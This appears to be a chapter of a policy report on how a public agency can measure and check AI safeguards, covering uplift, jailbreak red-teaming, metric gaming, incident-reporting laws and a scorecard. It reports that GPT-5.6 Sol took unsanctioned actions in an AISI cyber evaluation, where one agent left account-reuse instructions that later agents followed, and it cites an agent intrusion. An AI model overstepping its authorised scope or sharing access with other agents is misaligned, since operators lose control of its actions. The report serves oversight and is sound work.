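A poorly safeguarded model helps an attacker only if it is capable enough for the task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore defines uplift as what a strong, safeguarded model adds to what an attacker could already do with a weaker model that lacks effective safeguards. If the weaker model completes 60 out of 100 harmful tasks and the stronger one completes 70, the stronger model adds only 10, however easy it is to bypass. On harder tasks, the figures might be 5 and 50, so the stronger model would add 45 and its safeguards would matter far more.

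This definition gives developers an excuse for weak safeguards. Clymer and colleagues compare the assistant with a world in which nobody has deployed it. If that world contains other models that are just as capable and poorly protected, the new assistant's uplift is close to zero. Each developer can say the same about its own product while the total risk stays high. Anthropic argued similarly that other models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. A supervisor should therefore ask for one estimate with the rival models available, to show what restricting this product alone would achieve, and another without them, to show what common minimum safeguards could achieve.

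The benefits agency differs because only it has the data, so someone who wants a protected address cannot get it from another company's chatbot. But they can telephone the agency and pretend to be the claimant, or bribe an employee. If a caller can get the address in 20 minutes, raising the assistant's time to bypass from 7 hours to 70 will do little to protect the claimant. For this risk, the agency should compare all the routes to the data before it spends more on securing one of them.

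### What strong safeguards on the best models can buy

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models gain time, even if the outcome depends on the weakest adequate model. When a new dangerous capability first appears, only a few expensive systems have it, so the weakest adequate model may still be well protected. As algorithms and computing improve, developing a model with the same capability gets cheaper, and AISI considers it very difficult to ensure that every such model has good safeguards.

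AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before the capability becomes cheaply and widely available to malicious users. Defenders can use this time to repair vulnerable software, prepare emergency services or introduce new rules. In the safety case, such measures reduce the harm from each successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds, so they still reduce risk after the safeguards stop helping.

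The buffer may be short. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's comparison covers only cybersecurity capabilities, so it can't be applied directly to biology or to an agency's own data.

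The buffer lasts even 4 months only if the safeguards on every adequate closed model hold that long. If someone publishes a bypass for one of them after three weeks and its developer takes two months to close it, attackers have the capability from the time of publication. A government that relies on the buffer should therefore plan which repairs it can finish within a few months and arrange for developers to report unrepaired bypasses immediately, since each one may shorten the buffer.

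## Checking whether the metrics track harm or are being gamed

Suppose the benefits agency buys the product with the longest time to bypass, and that product leaks as many files as its rivals. Then the metric didn't help the agency choose, even if the vendor measured it correctly.

The agency can test a metric's validity by checking whether products with better figures later have fewer incidents and whether different measures of the same property agree. It also has to make sure that nobody uses a figure as evidence about something the test didn't cover.

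### When better security goes with more incidents

The obvious way to check a security metric against incidents is to compare organisations that score well with organisations that score badly. This invented example with 200 agencies shows why the result can be misleading:

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with sensitive data | 24 of 80 had an incident (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
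| Other agencies | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All agencies | 25 of 100 (25%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

Strong safeguards reduce incidents in both groups but look harmful in the bottom row, because agencies with sensitive data attract more attackers and therefore invest more in protection.

In *SoK*, a review of research on conventional cyber risk, Woods and Böhme (2021) show that simple statistics lead to this kind of error. More security spending, or even installing updates, can appear to go with more break-ins. When studies account for the threat and for how exposed an organisation is, security indicators explain an important part of the differences in break-ins, especially if the studies use several indicators. Woods and Böhme treat security as something nobody can observe directly, so each indicator is only a partial sign of it.

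Timing causes a similar problem, because many firms improve their security after an attack. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, dealt with this using survey data on 993 Israeli firms that knew of a 2017 government security directive. In the uncorrected data, firms with more precautions had more incidents.

The researchers then used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the number of precautions but should affect incidents only through them. Their instrument was whether a firm had fully implemented the directive, which came out well before the incidents in the survey. Firms that had done so used 15.8 of 20 listed precautions on average, and 42% had to deal with an incident within a year. The other firms used 14.7 precautions, and 49% had an incident. Dividing the differences gives a rough estimate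 of the effect of one more precaution:

*(42 − 49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −6 percentage points*

The full model also accounts for firm size, industry and use of cloud services. Gandal and colleagues estimate that six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and regular updates, together cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk.

The result depends on the assumption about the instrument. A firm that follows a directive of more than 140 pages may be careful in ways the survey did not ask about, in which case the effects of that general caution would be attributed to the precautions. Firms also reported their own precautions, and "incident" included attacks they had repelled. Only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported harm, too few for the researchers to study whether precautions reduced it.

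Gandal and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Liu and others used signs visible from outside, such as misconfigured networks and outgoing spam, to predict which organisations would later report a data breach. These crude measures had predictive value. They are closer to what a buyer needs, because they were taken before the breach and did not depend on the organisation's own account.

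Insurers also have a financial reason to check whether security metrics track harm. *A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* combines data on vulnerabilities, attempted email attacks, precautions and breaches at just under 1,000 small and medium-sized British firms, and finds meaningful correlations between breaches and the other variables. The data come from a single point in time, so they have the same timing problem as the uncorrected Israeli figures. An insurer can use a correlation to set prices without knowing its cause, but an agency deciding which safeguard to buy needs to know the cause.

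### Security scores and incidents at US agencies

US federal agencies are a useful test case because they have both security scores and incident counts. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), each agency's inspector general evaluates its security programme every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress, and GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) lists the incidents that agencies reported. The table sets them beside the ratings of 23 civilian agencies, which come from GAO for 2017 to 2020 and from FEDweek for the last two years:

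| Fiscal year | Agencies with an effective programme | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6 of 23 | 35,277 |
| 2018 | 6 of 23 | 31,107 |
| 2019 | 5 of 23 | 28,581 |
| 2020 | 7 of 23 | 30,819 |
| 2021 | 5 of 23 | 32,543 |
| 2022 | 8 of 23 | 30,659 |

The two columns have almost no correlation (−0.04). The year with the fewest incidents was also one of the two years with the fewest effective programmes. But six pairs of totals can't settle the question, because attackers' activity also changes from year to year.

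*Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) used more detailed data, with 91 yearly scores on a 0–100 scale from 23 agencies between 2012 and 2015. It compared each agency with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between agencies, such as how attractive their data are to attackers. A score 10 points higher was associated with about 8% fewer reported incidents, but this was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The link was clearer for unauthorised access, though it was weaker in agencies that spent more of their IT budget on new systems. For policy violations, such as sending personal data without encryption, higher scores were associated with slightly more incidents.

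In the same data, 10% more security spending was associated with about 2% more incidents. Attacks may have prompted the spending, or the money may have paid for monitoring that detected more incidents.

The scores themselves are also imprecise. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes this to unclear guidance to inspectors, and agencies and inspectors later told GAO that some of the metrics did not evaluate security programmes accurately. Random errors in a score make any real link with incidents look weaker than it is. The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest benefit from higher scores, but it does not justify a supervisor treating a good score as a sign of low risk.

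Equifax was advertising three security certifications when attackers stole the financial profiles of more than 145 million people from it in 2017, according to *Information Security Trust and Outcomes* (Stiles, 2018). A buyer therefore can't treat a certificate as proof of security, though one breach doesn't show that certified firms are breached as often as others. Stiles also followed one organisation through an outside FISMA assessment, which exaggerated the importance of isolated controls and missed broader risks.

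### What would count as evidence for AI systems

Findings about passwords and updates may not carry over to time to bypass. Timm and colleagues of FAR.AI ranked models by how many universal jailbreaks they found in each, but did not compare the ranking with later incidents. They also did not directly assess whether the models' answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. A vendor that claims its score predicts incidents should be able to name a study that shows this.

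Such a study would measure time to bypass for many products, then count each product's incidents over the following year. It would have to account for how much people use each product, how many attackers it attracts and how well its operator detects incidents. Otherwise a strong product with good monitoring could look less secure than a weak one whose operator detects no incidents.

The study would also need many incidents. Suppose half the products have strong safeguards and really do have half as many incidents as the rest. Even with equal use and equal monitoring, the researchers would need about 70 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No single agency is likely to record that many.

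Agreement between measures is easier to check. Timm and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement) between the success rates of their random and expert-built attacks across ten combinations of model and domain. This suggests the weak points are real and not an accident of which attacks they drew. But both sets used the same techniques, requests and automated judge, so a flaw in any of these would affect both rankings. The ten combinations also cover only two models, the ones that failed the test.

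Agreement between fully independent teams would be stronger evidence, but FAR.AI and AISI reached different results for GPT-5.6 because their attackers differed. "Resistance to universal jailbreaks" is therefore too broad a name for what either team measured, and the label for each result should include the attacker model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and overstepped in another

The clearest mismatch of 2026 between a good security result and an unwanted event also involved the same model. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. Less than two weeks later, it took 2 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in its cyber evaluation.

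| | FAR.AI's test | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Week of 13 July | 25 to 28 July |
| The model's task | Answer harmful requests in a chat | Solve a cybersecurity challenge as an agent |
| Attacker | 1,500 prepared attacks | None |
| Safeguards | The provider's normal defences | Cyber classifiers switched off |
| Internet access | No agent set-up | Open |
| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | 2 unsanctioned actions, both in 1 of 35 runs |

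These results are compatible because FAR.AI tested whether the model resists people who want harmful help, while AISI tested whether it stays within its authorised scope when working on a task from its own operator. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Timm and colleagues state that their standard doesn't cover failures other than misuse and that a pass does not guarantee security. A buyer would therefore be wrong to read "no jailbreaks" as "safe to connect to our case database".

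The configurations also differed, so the comparison can't show how the product on sale would behave as an agent. The classifiers might have blocked the two actions, but they are meant to prevent misuse by users and might have missed them. To find out, testers would have to run the same agent tasks with the classifiers on and off.

One run in 35 is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 15%. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not independent. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI also reports that a faulty task description led agents in some runs to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended scope, so the rate partly reflects how the testers set the task. The agency should measure its assistant's rate on the agency's own tasks, including a few that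 the assistant lacks the permissions to complete.

### Goodhart's law

A metric that tracked harm last year may stop doing so once a contract depends on it. When people are rewarded for improving a measure, they find ways to do it without improving what it was supposed to measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose an hour of repairing safeguards raises a vendor's test score by 1 point, and an hour of practising for the test raises it by 3. Before the score mattered, nobody practised, and a high score meant good safeguards. After an agency offers a bonus for each point, a vendor with 100 spare hours can gain 300 points by practising, without repairing anything. Any earlier study that validated the score covered vendors who were not yet trying to raise it, so the agency has to repeat the validation after it introduces the bonus.

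The federal security scores illustrate the problem. SC Media's *2 minutes on … Is FISMA effective?* quotes a critic who said the process "quickly devolved into a paperwork compliance exercise". AFCEA, a military communications association, reported a survey of agencies' security chiefs in which 36% attributed better grades to changes in the certification process, such as streamlining it or giving it more resources, while only 16% named enforceable security policies. Better paperwork can improve security somewhat, but a grade that rises mainly through paperwork is a poor guide to how well an agency would withstand an attack.

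Gaming need not be dishonest. A team under pressure may choose the testers who are available at short notice, who also happen to be inexperienced. For the agency, the effect on the number is the same. These are the most likely ways in which each metric can improve while security does not:

| Metric | How the number improves | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | The team repeats an easy exercise | Most requests also appear in earlier transcripts | Compare transcripts and plant weaknesses |
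| Time to bypass | The vendor hires weak attackers or picks narrow requests | Outsiders are much faster, or new requests get through more often | Outside replication and undisclosed requests |
| Incident response times | Staff declare detection late | Someone opened the alert long before the declaration | Raw logs and unannounced drills |
| Number of incidents | Managers reclassify incidents | The total drops when a definition changes | Count under both definitions and read excluded cases |
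| Anomalous events | Someone raises the alert threshold | Alerts drop on the day of a settings change | Send the same planted attacks before and after |

### Reclassified incidents

Changing which incidents must be reported can sharply reduce the total, which readers may mistake for an improvement in security. Federal agencies reported 77,183 incidents in fiscal year 2015 and 30,899 in 2016, a fall of 60%, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had stopped requiring them to report incidents that did not affect their operations. The change had a sensible purpose, to focus attention on the incidents that matter. CyberScoop reported that an official warned that the new figures were not comparable with earlier ones.

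Incidents rose by 14% to 35,277 in 2017, according to OMB (2017), but the number of "major" incidents fell from 16 to 5. Even without a change of rules, an official could quote the rise to argue for a bigger budget or the fall to report good news. Agency heads decided which incidents were major in 2016, so that year's count of 16 also depends on their judgement.

With AI agents, vendors can also choose which unit to count. A vendor could report events like those in AISI's evaluation as 19 actions, 10 runs or a single incident. The agency should fix the unit in the contract and ask for the events behind each count. If a definition has to change, the vendor should count one full year of events under both the old and new definitions.

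It also helps to read a random sample of the events the vendor excluded from its incident count. If agency staff would have classified 6 of 30 sampled "near-misses" as incidents, the vendor's count is too low, and the agency can estimate by how much.

### Outside replication and undisclosed requests

A vendor reports 300 hours of red-teaming without a bypass. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one bypass per 100 hours. The agency hires an outside team, which finds four bypasses in 100 hours on the same version. At the rate of one per 100 hours, a team would find four or more in that time only about 2% of the time. The vendor's testers were probably less skilled, had less access, or counted fewer results as bypasses. The agency can reject the 300 hours as evidence without proving which of these it was.

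To detect whether an assistant has been tuned to the test, the agency can write 200 requests and split them at random, giving the vendor 100 for its own testing and keeping the other 100 secret. Because the split is random, the secret requests are not systematically harder. If the assistant blocks 97 of the disclosed requests and 78 of the secret ones in the final test, the gap of 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 10 to 28) shows how much the vendor's preparation inflated the result, and the agency should use the 78% figure.

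If the vendor hosts the product, secret test requests appear in its logs as soon as the agency sends them, so the agency needs some new ones for each test. Public rankings have the same problem. Timm and colleagues gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, which helps them fix weaknesses but also lets them block only the tested attacks. The researchers plan to revise their attacks periodically.

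Replication is also useful for a tester's own incidents, because staff who investigate honestly can still overlook an assumption they all share. AISI intends to have METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, independently review its July incident.

### Raw logs and unannounced drills

To check response times, the agency needs the original records of who opened each alert and when. Suppose a vendor contained 20 incidents last year and claims that each took less than an hour, but in 4 of them an employee had read the alert a day before anyone declared an incident. If the agency checks 5 randomly chosen incidents against the logs, it has a 72% chance of selecting at least one of those 4. With 10 incidents, the chance is 96%.

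The agency has to choose the incidents itself, after the vendor has submitted its figures. It should also require the vendor to copy log entries immediately to storage that the vendor's staff cannot edit. Otherwise the vendor could declare an incident late and edit the log to match. A cluster of times just below the contractual limit is another reason to look closely, though staff who work hard to meet a deadline produce the same pattern.

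Logs don't include incidents that no alert recorded, so drills are also necessary. If a vendor claims to notice 95% of incidents within a day, the agency can plant 10 harmless test incidents at irregular times. If the claim were true, staff would miss 4 or more in only about 1 of every 1,000 such series. Ten drills are too few to measure the detection rate precisely, but they are enough to refute an exaggerated claim.

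Drills work only if the people on duty don't expect them. One senior person at the vendor has to know about the drill, to stop staff from shutting down a service that claimants need or reporting a fictitious leak to the authorities. The planted incidents should also vary from drill to drill.

### What the checks cost

At an assumed $200 an hour, the outside team's 100 hours cost $20,000. Drills take time from people who may have real incidents to handle, and after several drills staff may dismiss a real leak as another exercise. Raw logs contain claimants' personal data, so inspectors should read them on the agency's premises and take away only the timestamps. These burdens are a reason to check the two or three figures that decide a contract and to check the rest only occasionally, at random. The vendor should not know in advance which figures the agency will choose.

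Publishing these figures may help attackers as well as buyers. A criminal can use a table of prices per jailbreak to choose which model to try and to see in which domain its safeguards are weakest. The table may also encourage people who would otherwise have assumed that an attack was too difficult to try.

The risk of publishing a ranking depends on how much an attacker would otherwise spend to find a weakness. When a search costs about $58, as it did for the weakest model in FAR.AI's test, a determined attacker can find the weakness without a ranking. The ranking mainly saves the attacker the effort of trying stronger models first. Buyers who cannot run such tests gain more from it than attackers do, and a poor public result gives a provider a reason to fix its product.

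Evidence from conventional software supports both sides. According to Pang and Tanriverdi's summary, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that full disclosure of a vulnerability made attacks spread faster but also shortened the vulnerability's life. They studied disclosure of the vulnerabilities themselves, which are far more useful to an attacker than metrics such as a time or a price. Timm and colleagues withhold details of vulnerabilities from the public version of their report and offer the full version to government bodies, developers and established researchers on request.

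The case for publishing immediately is weaker for the benefits agency's own assistant. Few outsiders need to know that its safeguards held for only 20 minutes, and publishing that figure would put at risk the claimants whose addresses it protects. The agency should give the figure to its supervisor and the vendor at once, and publish it only after a retest shows that the weakness is fixed. But if the agency never publishes bad results, outsiders can't tell whether it is secure or just withholding them.

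Agencies can also compare themselves with others without revealing their own figures. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes cryptographic methods that let a group of organisations compute joint statistics on security, incidents and losses from data each member keeps private. The benefits agency could learn, for example, that its time to detect is twice the group's average, without attackers learning which member is slowest. The methods don't check whether the data are accurate, so a member that declares its incidents late will distort the average.

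## Choosing a set of metrics and obtaining the data

A government body needs access to read a vendor's raw logs or repeat its tests. The benefits agency gets it through its contract, a supervisor through statutes, and a public laboratory such as AISI mostly through the developer's consent.

### Contracts, statutes and voluntary agreements

The contract is the agency's best source of data because it can cover the exact configuration that claimants use. The agency can ask for transcripts, timestamps, retest dates and the right to bring in its own testers, but only before it signs. A small agency may not get these terms from a large developer, in which case it could buy jointly with other agencies or give the assistant fewer permissions so that less depends on the missing evidence.

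State laws on frontier AI will help the agency less. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. These developers must report certain incidents to a state office, but all three states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California's legislature and governor can see the reports, though their copies may omit details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. The summaries don't name developers, so the agency may not be able to tell from them whether its own vendor had an incident.

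The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and that New York and Illinois may also share them with other authorities. As a public body, the benefits agency could therefore also ask the state office for any report about its vendor's model, though the office is free to refuse.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request information from developers of general-purpose models, get access to the models and order recalls. The Commission could request records that an incident report would not contain, such as a log of all red-team attempts, including unsuccessful ones.

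Government test laboratories get access to models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release. Tests with such access can produce bypass times, which state incident reports don't have to include. But a developer can end a voluntary agreement, and much of what the public knows about AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's own system cards. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor for the laboratory's full report.

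The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. The Associated Press reported that leading technology companies signed it to police their own AI development. Because an agency can't enforce the accord, the agency should put any figures it needs into the contract.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The state deadlines in the table below come from the texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk.

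The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most advanced general-purpose models. Freshfields describes the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. For the general-purpose models, the voluntary code of practice contains the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These range from 2 to 15 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and BCLP lists the two shortest.

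| Rule | What developers or providers report | Deadline | Start of the clock | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 2 days in certain urgent cases | The provider becomes aware | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, at most 15 days for other harm | The developer becomes aware | Legal duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
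| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |

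If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The dates for high-risk systems reflect a postponement the EU adopted in July 2026, as National Law Review reported.

### Which moment starts the clock

Suppose a developer's agents break into another company on 1 March. On 10 March, an engineer finds enough evidence for a reasonable belief that this is a reportable incident. The developer's lawyers confirm it on 20 March. If the incident qualifies under every rule, these are the latest dates for the report:

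| Rule and starting point | Latest date |
|---|---|
| New York or Illinois, from the engineer's finding | 13 March |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach, from the engineer's finding | 15 March |
| New York, from the lawyers' confirmation | 23 March |
| California, from the engineer's finding | 25 March |
| California, from the lawyers' confirmation | 4 April |

California's reporting deadline can move by ten days depending on what "discovering" means. The statute counts from discovery, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of the bill that developers must report within 15 days "of the incident", which would make the deadline 16 March.

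New York's text joins its two starting points with "or" without specifying which prevails. A developer might argue for the later one, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) treats reasonable belief as the standard. Illinois uses only reasonable belief. A supervisor can check this more easily because logs can show when an employee saw the evidence, whereas the developer chooses when its lawyers reach a conclusion.

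A supervisor also needs to know that, under the EU code, reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reasonably suspects its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The developer has to report this within two days of becoming aware, even if it hasn't yet proved the cause.

### Most incidents are too small for the state laws

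All three state laws define a critical safety incident as one of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
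- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The benefits agency's 300 misdirected files fit none of these descriptions, and the intrusion at Hugging Face might not either. Published accounts of the intrusion mention no injuries or billion-dollar losses, so only the rule on deception could apply. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the legal sense.

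LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the high threshold for catastrophic risk and finds it unclear what consequences a company's incident report will have. A year without reports in California would therefore be weak evidence of how well safeguards work, because hundreds of smaller bypasses could still have occurred.

The EU code requires developers to report some kinds of harm that are less severe than those California requires them to report. It covers serious harm to a person's health, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. If a general-purpose model helped a violent former partner find a claimant, its developer might have to report this in the EU but not in California.

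*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives a reason to collect incident reports even when developers test carefully before release. It draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. Audits before deployment may miss abilities that appear later. This argument also supports collecting reports of near-misses, since a state that receives reports only of disasters can't use smaller events as warnings.

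### Notification deadlines do not limit detection or repair

The deadlines in the table run only from when a developer knows about an incident or has enough evidence of it, so a developer can meet them all and still take nine months to notice an incident. Better monitoring can therefore give a developer more incidents to report.

The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission argues for keeping continuous records because early signs of an incident are often scattered, and systems may overwrite them before the provider becomes aware. The Commission also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers less reluctant to file one.

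The state reports contain too little information to calculate a response time. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A report filed on 16 March about an incident on 1 March could describe fifteen days of active harm or an attack that ended in a minute.

Reports under the EU code are more useful. They include a timeline, the chain of events, the harm, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A supervisor could often calculate time to detect and time to contain from these reports, but would still have to ask for the date of the retest to calculate time to verified repair.

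New York could close this gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, including information from after an incident. The office could ask for the timestamps of the first action, the first alert a person read, containment, repair and retest.

Federal rules could also change where reports go. New York and Illinois both let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. New York still gets a copy of each incident report in that case, but the Illinois act doesn't provide for this, so a developer that switched to the federal standard might stop sending its reports to Illinois.

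### What the Illinois audits will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The benefits agency could copy both conditions into its own contracts.

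The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and risk disclosures. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its safeguards and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The act does not prescribe a number of testing hours, a time to bypass or a repair deadline.

How much the audit can establish therefore depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer promises in its framework that "outside experts will test safeguards before launch", one afternoon of testing might be enough to comply. If it promises ten testers for 40 hours each and a retest within 30 days, the auditor has figures to check. But false statements about compliance can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

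The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying. That could make it hard to recalculate response times from logs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Agencies outside Illinois can read both, so from 2028 any buyer should ask whether its vendor's audit covered the safeguards the buyer depends on.

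### What official guidance offers

NIST's general guide to security measurement, SP 800-55, distinguishes measures of implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact, which correspond roughly to activity, resistance, response and outcome. For the agency's assistant, examples are the number of red-team exercises, the share of testers who find a bypass, the time to contain an incident and the number of misdirected files. An organization that reports only implementation measures can use this list to see which other kinds it is missing.

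Other federal schemes mostly assess security management in general. Under FISMA, inspectors general rate agencies on a five-level maturity scale and normally consider level 4 effective. FedRAMP's newer certification path uses key security indicators, which are short descriptions of capabilities that a cloud provider must demonstrate. The 2025 set covers subjects like incident response and recovery, but has no indicator for how long an AI safeguard resists attack.

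NIST is also preparing guidance specifically for AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, is organised by the outcomes of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attacks that use AI. An outcome such as detecting harmful events still needs a metric, for instance the share of planted incidents that staff notice within a week.

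The planned control overlays, which adapt NIST's large catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system, go into more detail. NIST (2026) published an outline for predictive AI in January 2026, using as examples software that predicts when machines need maintenance and software that screens job applicants. The proposed controls include penetration testing, quality metrics for developers, continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures. The list does not include time to bypass, but NIST describes it as incomplete. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI and for agents, and intends to finish the series in 2027. Those volumes will be more relevant to the agency's assistant, which is a generative system that takes actions.

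The European Commission's EU code comes closest to requiring a measure of bypass. It commits signatories to evaluating their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Time to bypass would be useful evidence in these evaluations, but the code sets no minimum time.

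The same text calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate", but this applies to the networks and buildings that protect a developer's model. As with FedRAMP's exercises, a developer could satisfy that clause without testing the model itself, so a supervisor should count attacks on networks separately from attacks on the model.

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design the tests and analyse the results. Even if one tester attacked for eight hours on all 20 days and found no bypass, the rule of three would only exclude rates above one bypass per 53 hours (160 / 3).

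### A scorecard for the benefits agency

The agency has access to its contract, its own logs and an outside red team. Its managers want a set of figures that fits on one page, and each figure has to affect a decision. They choose eight:

| Metric | Definition | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to bypass | Professional testers with ordinary accounts who extract one complete protected address within 40 hours each | Share of testers | Outside red team |
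| Strength of the red team | Planted weaknesses that the red team finds | Share of weaknesses | The agency's list of planted weaknesses |
| Errors in normal use | Realistic tasks in which the assistant sends a file to the wrong address | Share of tasks | The agency's own software test |
| Detection | Planted file transfers that staff notice within a week | Share of transfers | Unannounced drills |
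| Time to contain | From detection to the moment the activity can no longer continue, for each severe incident | Hours | Raw logs |
| Time to verified repair | From detection to a retest in which the attack and its variations fail, for each severe weakness | Days | Vendor's records and outside retests |
| Availability | Time in which the assistant gives correct answers, with safety shutdowns listed separately | Share of the year | Monitoring script |
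| Wrongful disclosures | Cases in which a claimant's data reached someone else | Number per year | Incident log, adjusted for missed cases |

The next table contains invented results for one year. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, except that the range for wrongful disclosures reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate.

| Metric | Result | Decision it triggers | What it cannot show |
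|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to bypass | 3 of 10, or 30% (7% to 65%) | After any success, the agency blocks the assistant's access to protected addresses until a retest | What attackers with more time or inside knowledge could do |
| Strength of the red team | 6 of 12, or 50% (21% to 79%) | Below 75%, the agency changes the testers or buys more hours | Whether real weaknesses are as easy to find |
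| Errors in normal use | 2 of 400, or 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) | After any error, an employee approves each file before it leaves | Errors in tasks that nobody thought to test |
| Detection | 12 of 20, or 60% (36% to 81%) | Below 90%, the agency improves monitoring and staffs it at weekends | Whether staff would notice a different kind of incident |
| Time to contain | 1, 2, 2, 3 and 200 hours; complete list | Above 4 hours, managers review the incident | How long the harm continued before detection |
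| Time to verified repair | 13, 20 and 41 days; one weakness still open after 75 | Above 30 days, the agency switches off the affected function | Other weaknesses that lead to the same harm |
| Availability | 99.3%, with 62 hours of downtime, 24 of them for safety; each outage accurate to about a minute | Below 99%, the agency adds telephone staff and reviews the hosting | How secure the assistant is |
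| Wrongful disclosures | 14 recorded, about 23 estimated (17 to 39) | Above 10 recorded cases, senior management decides whether the assistant may continue to send files | How badly each claimant was affected |

The set of metrics omits two of the five items in NIST's Playbook: the number of red-team exercises and the number of anomalous events. The agency records both, but its managers couldn't tell from either number what to change.

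The agency needs more certainty for some decisions than for others. The red team's result of 50% is compatible with a true rate above 75%, but trying different testers next time costs little, so weak evidence is enough. The evidence on detection is stronger, since even the upper end of the interval is below the 90% target. But replacing the vendor would be expensive and disruptive, so the agency would want a larger test first.

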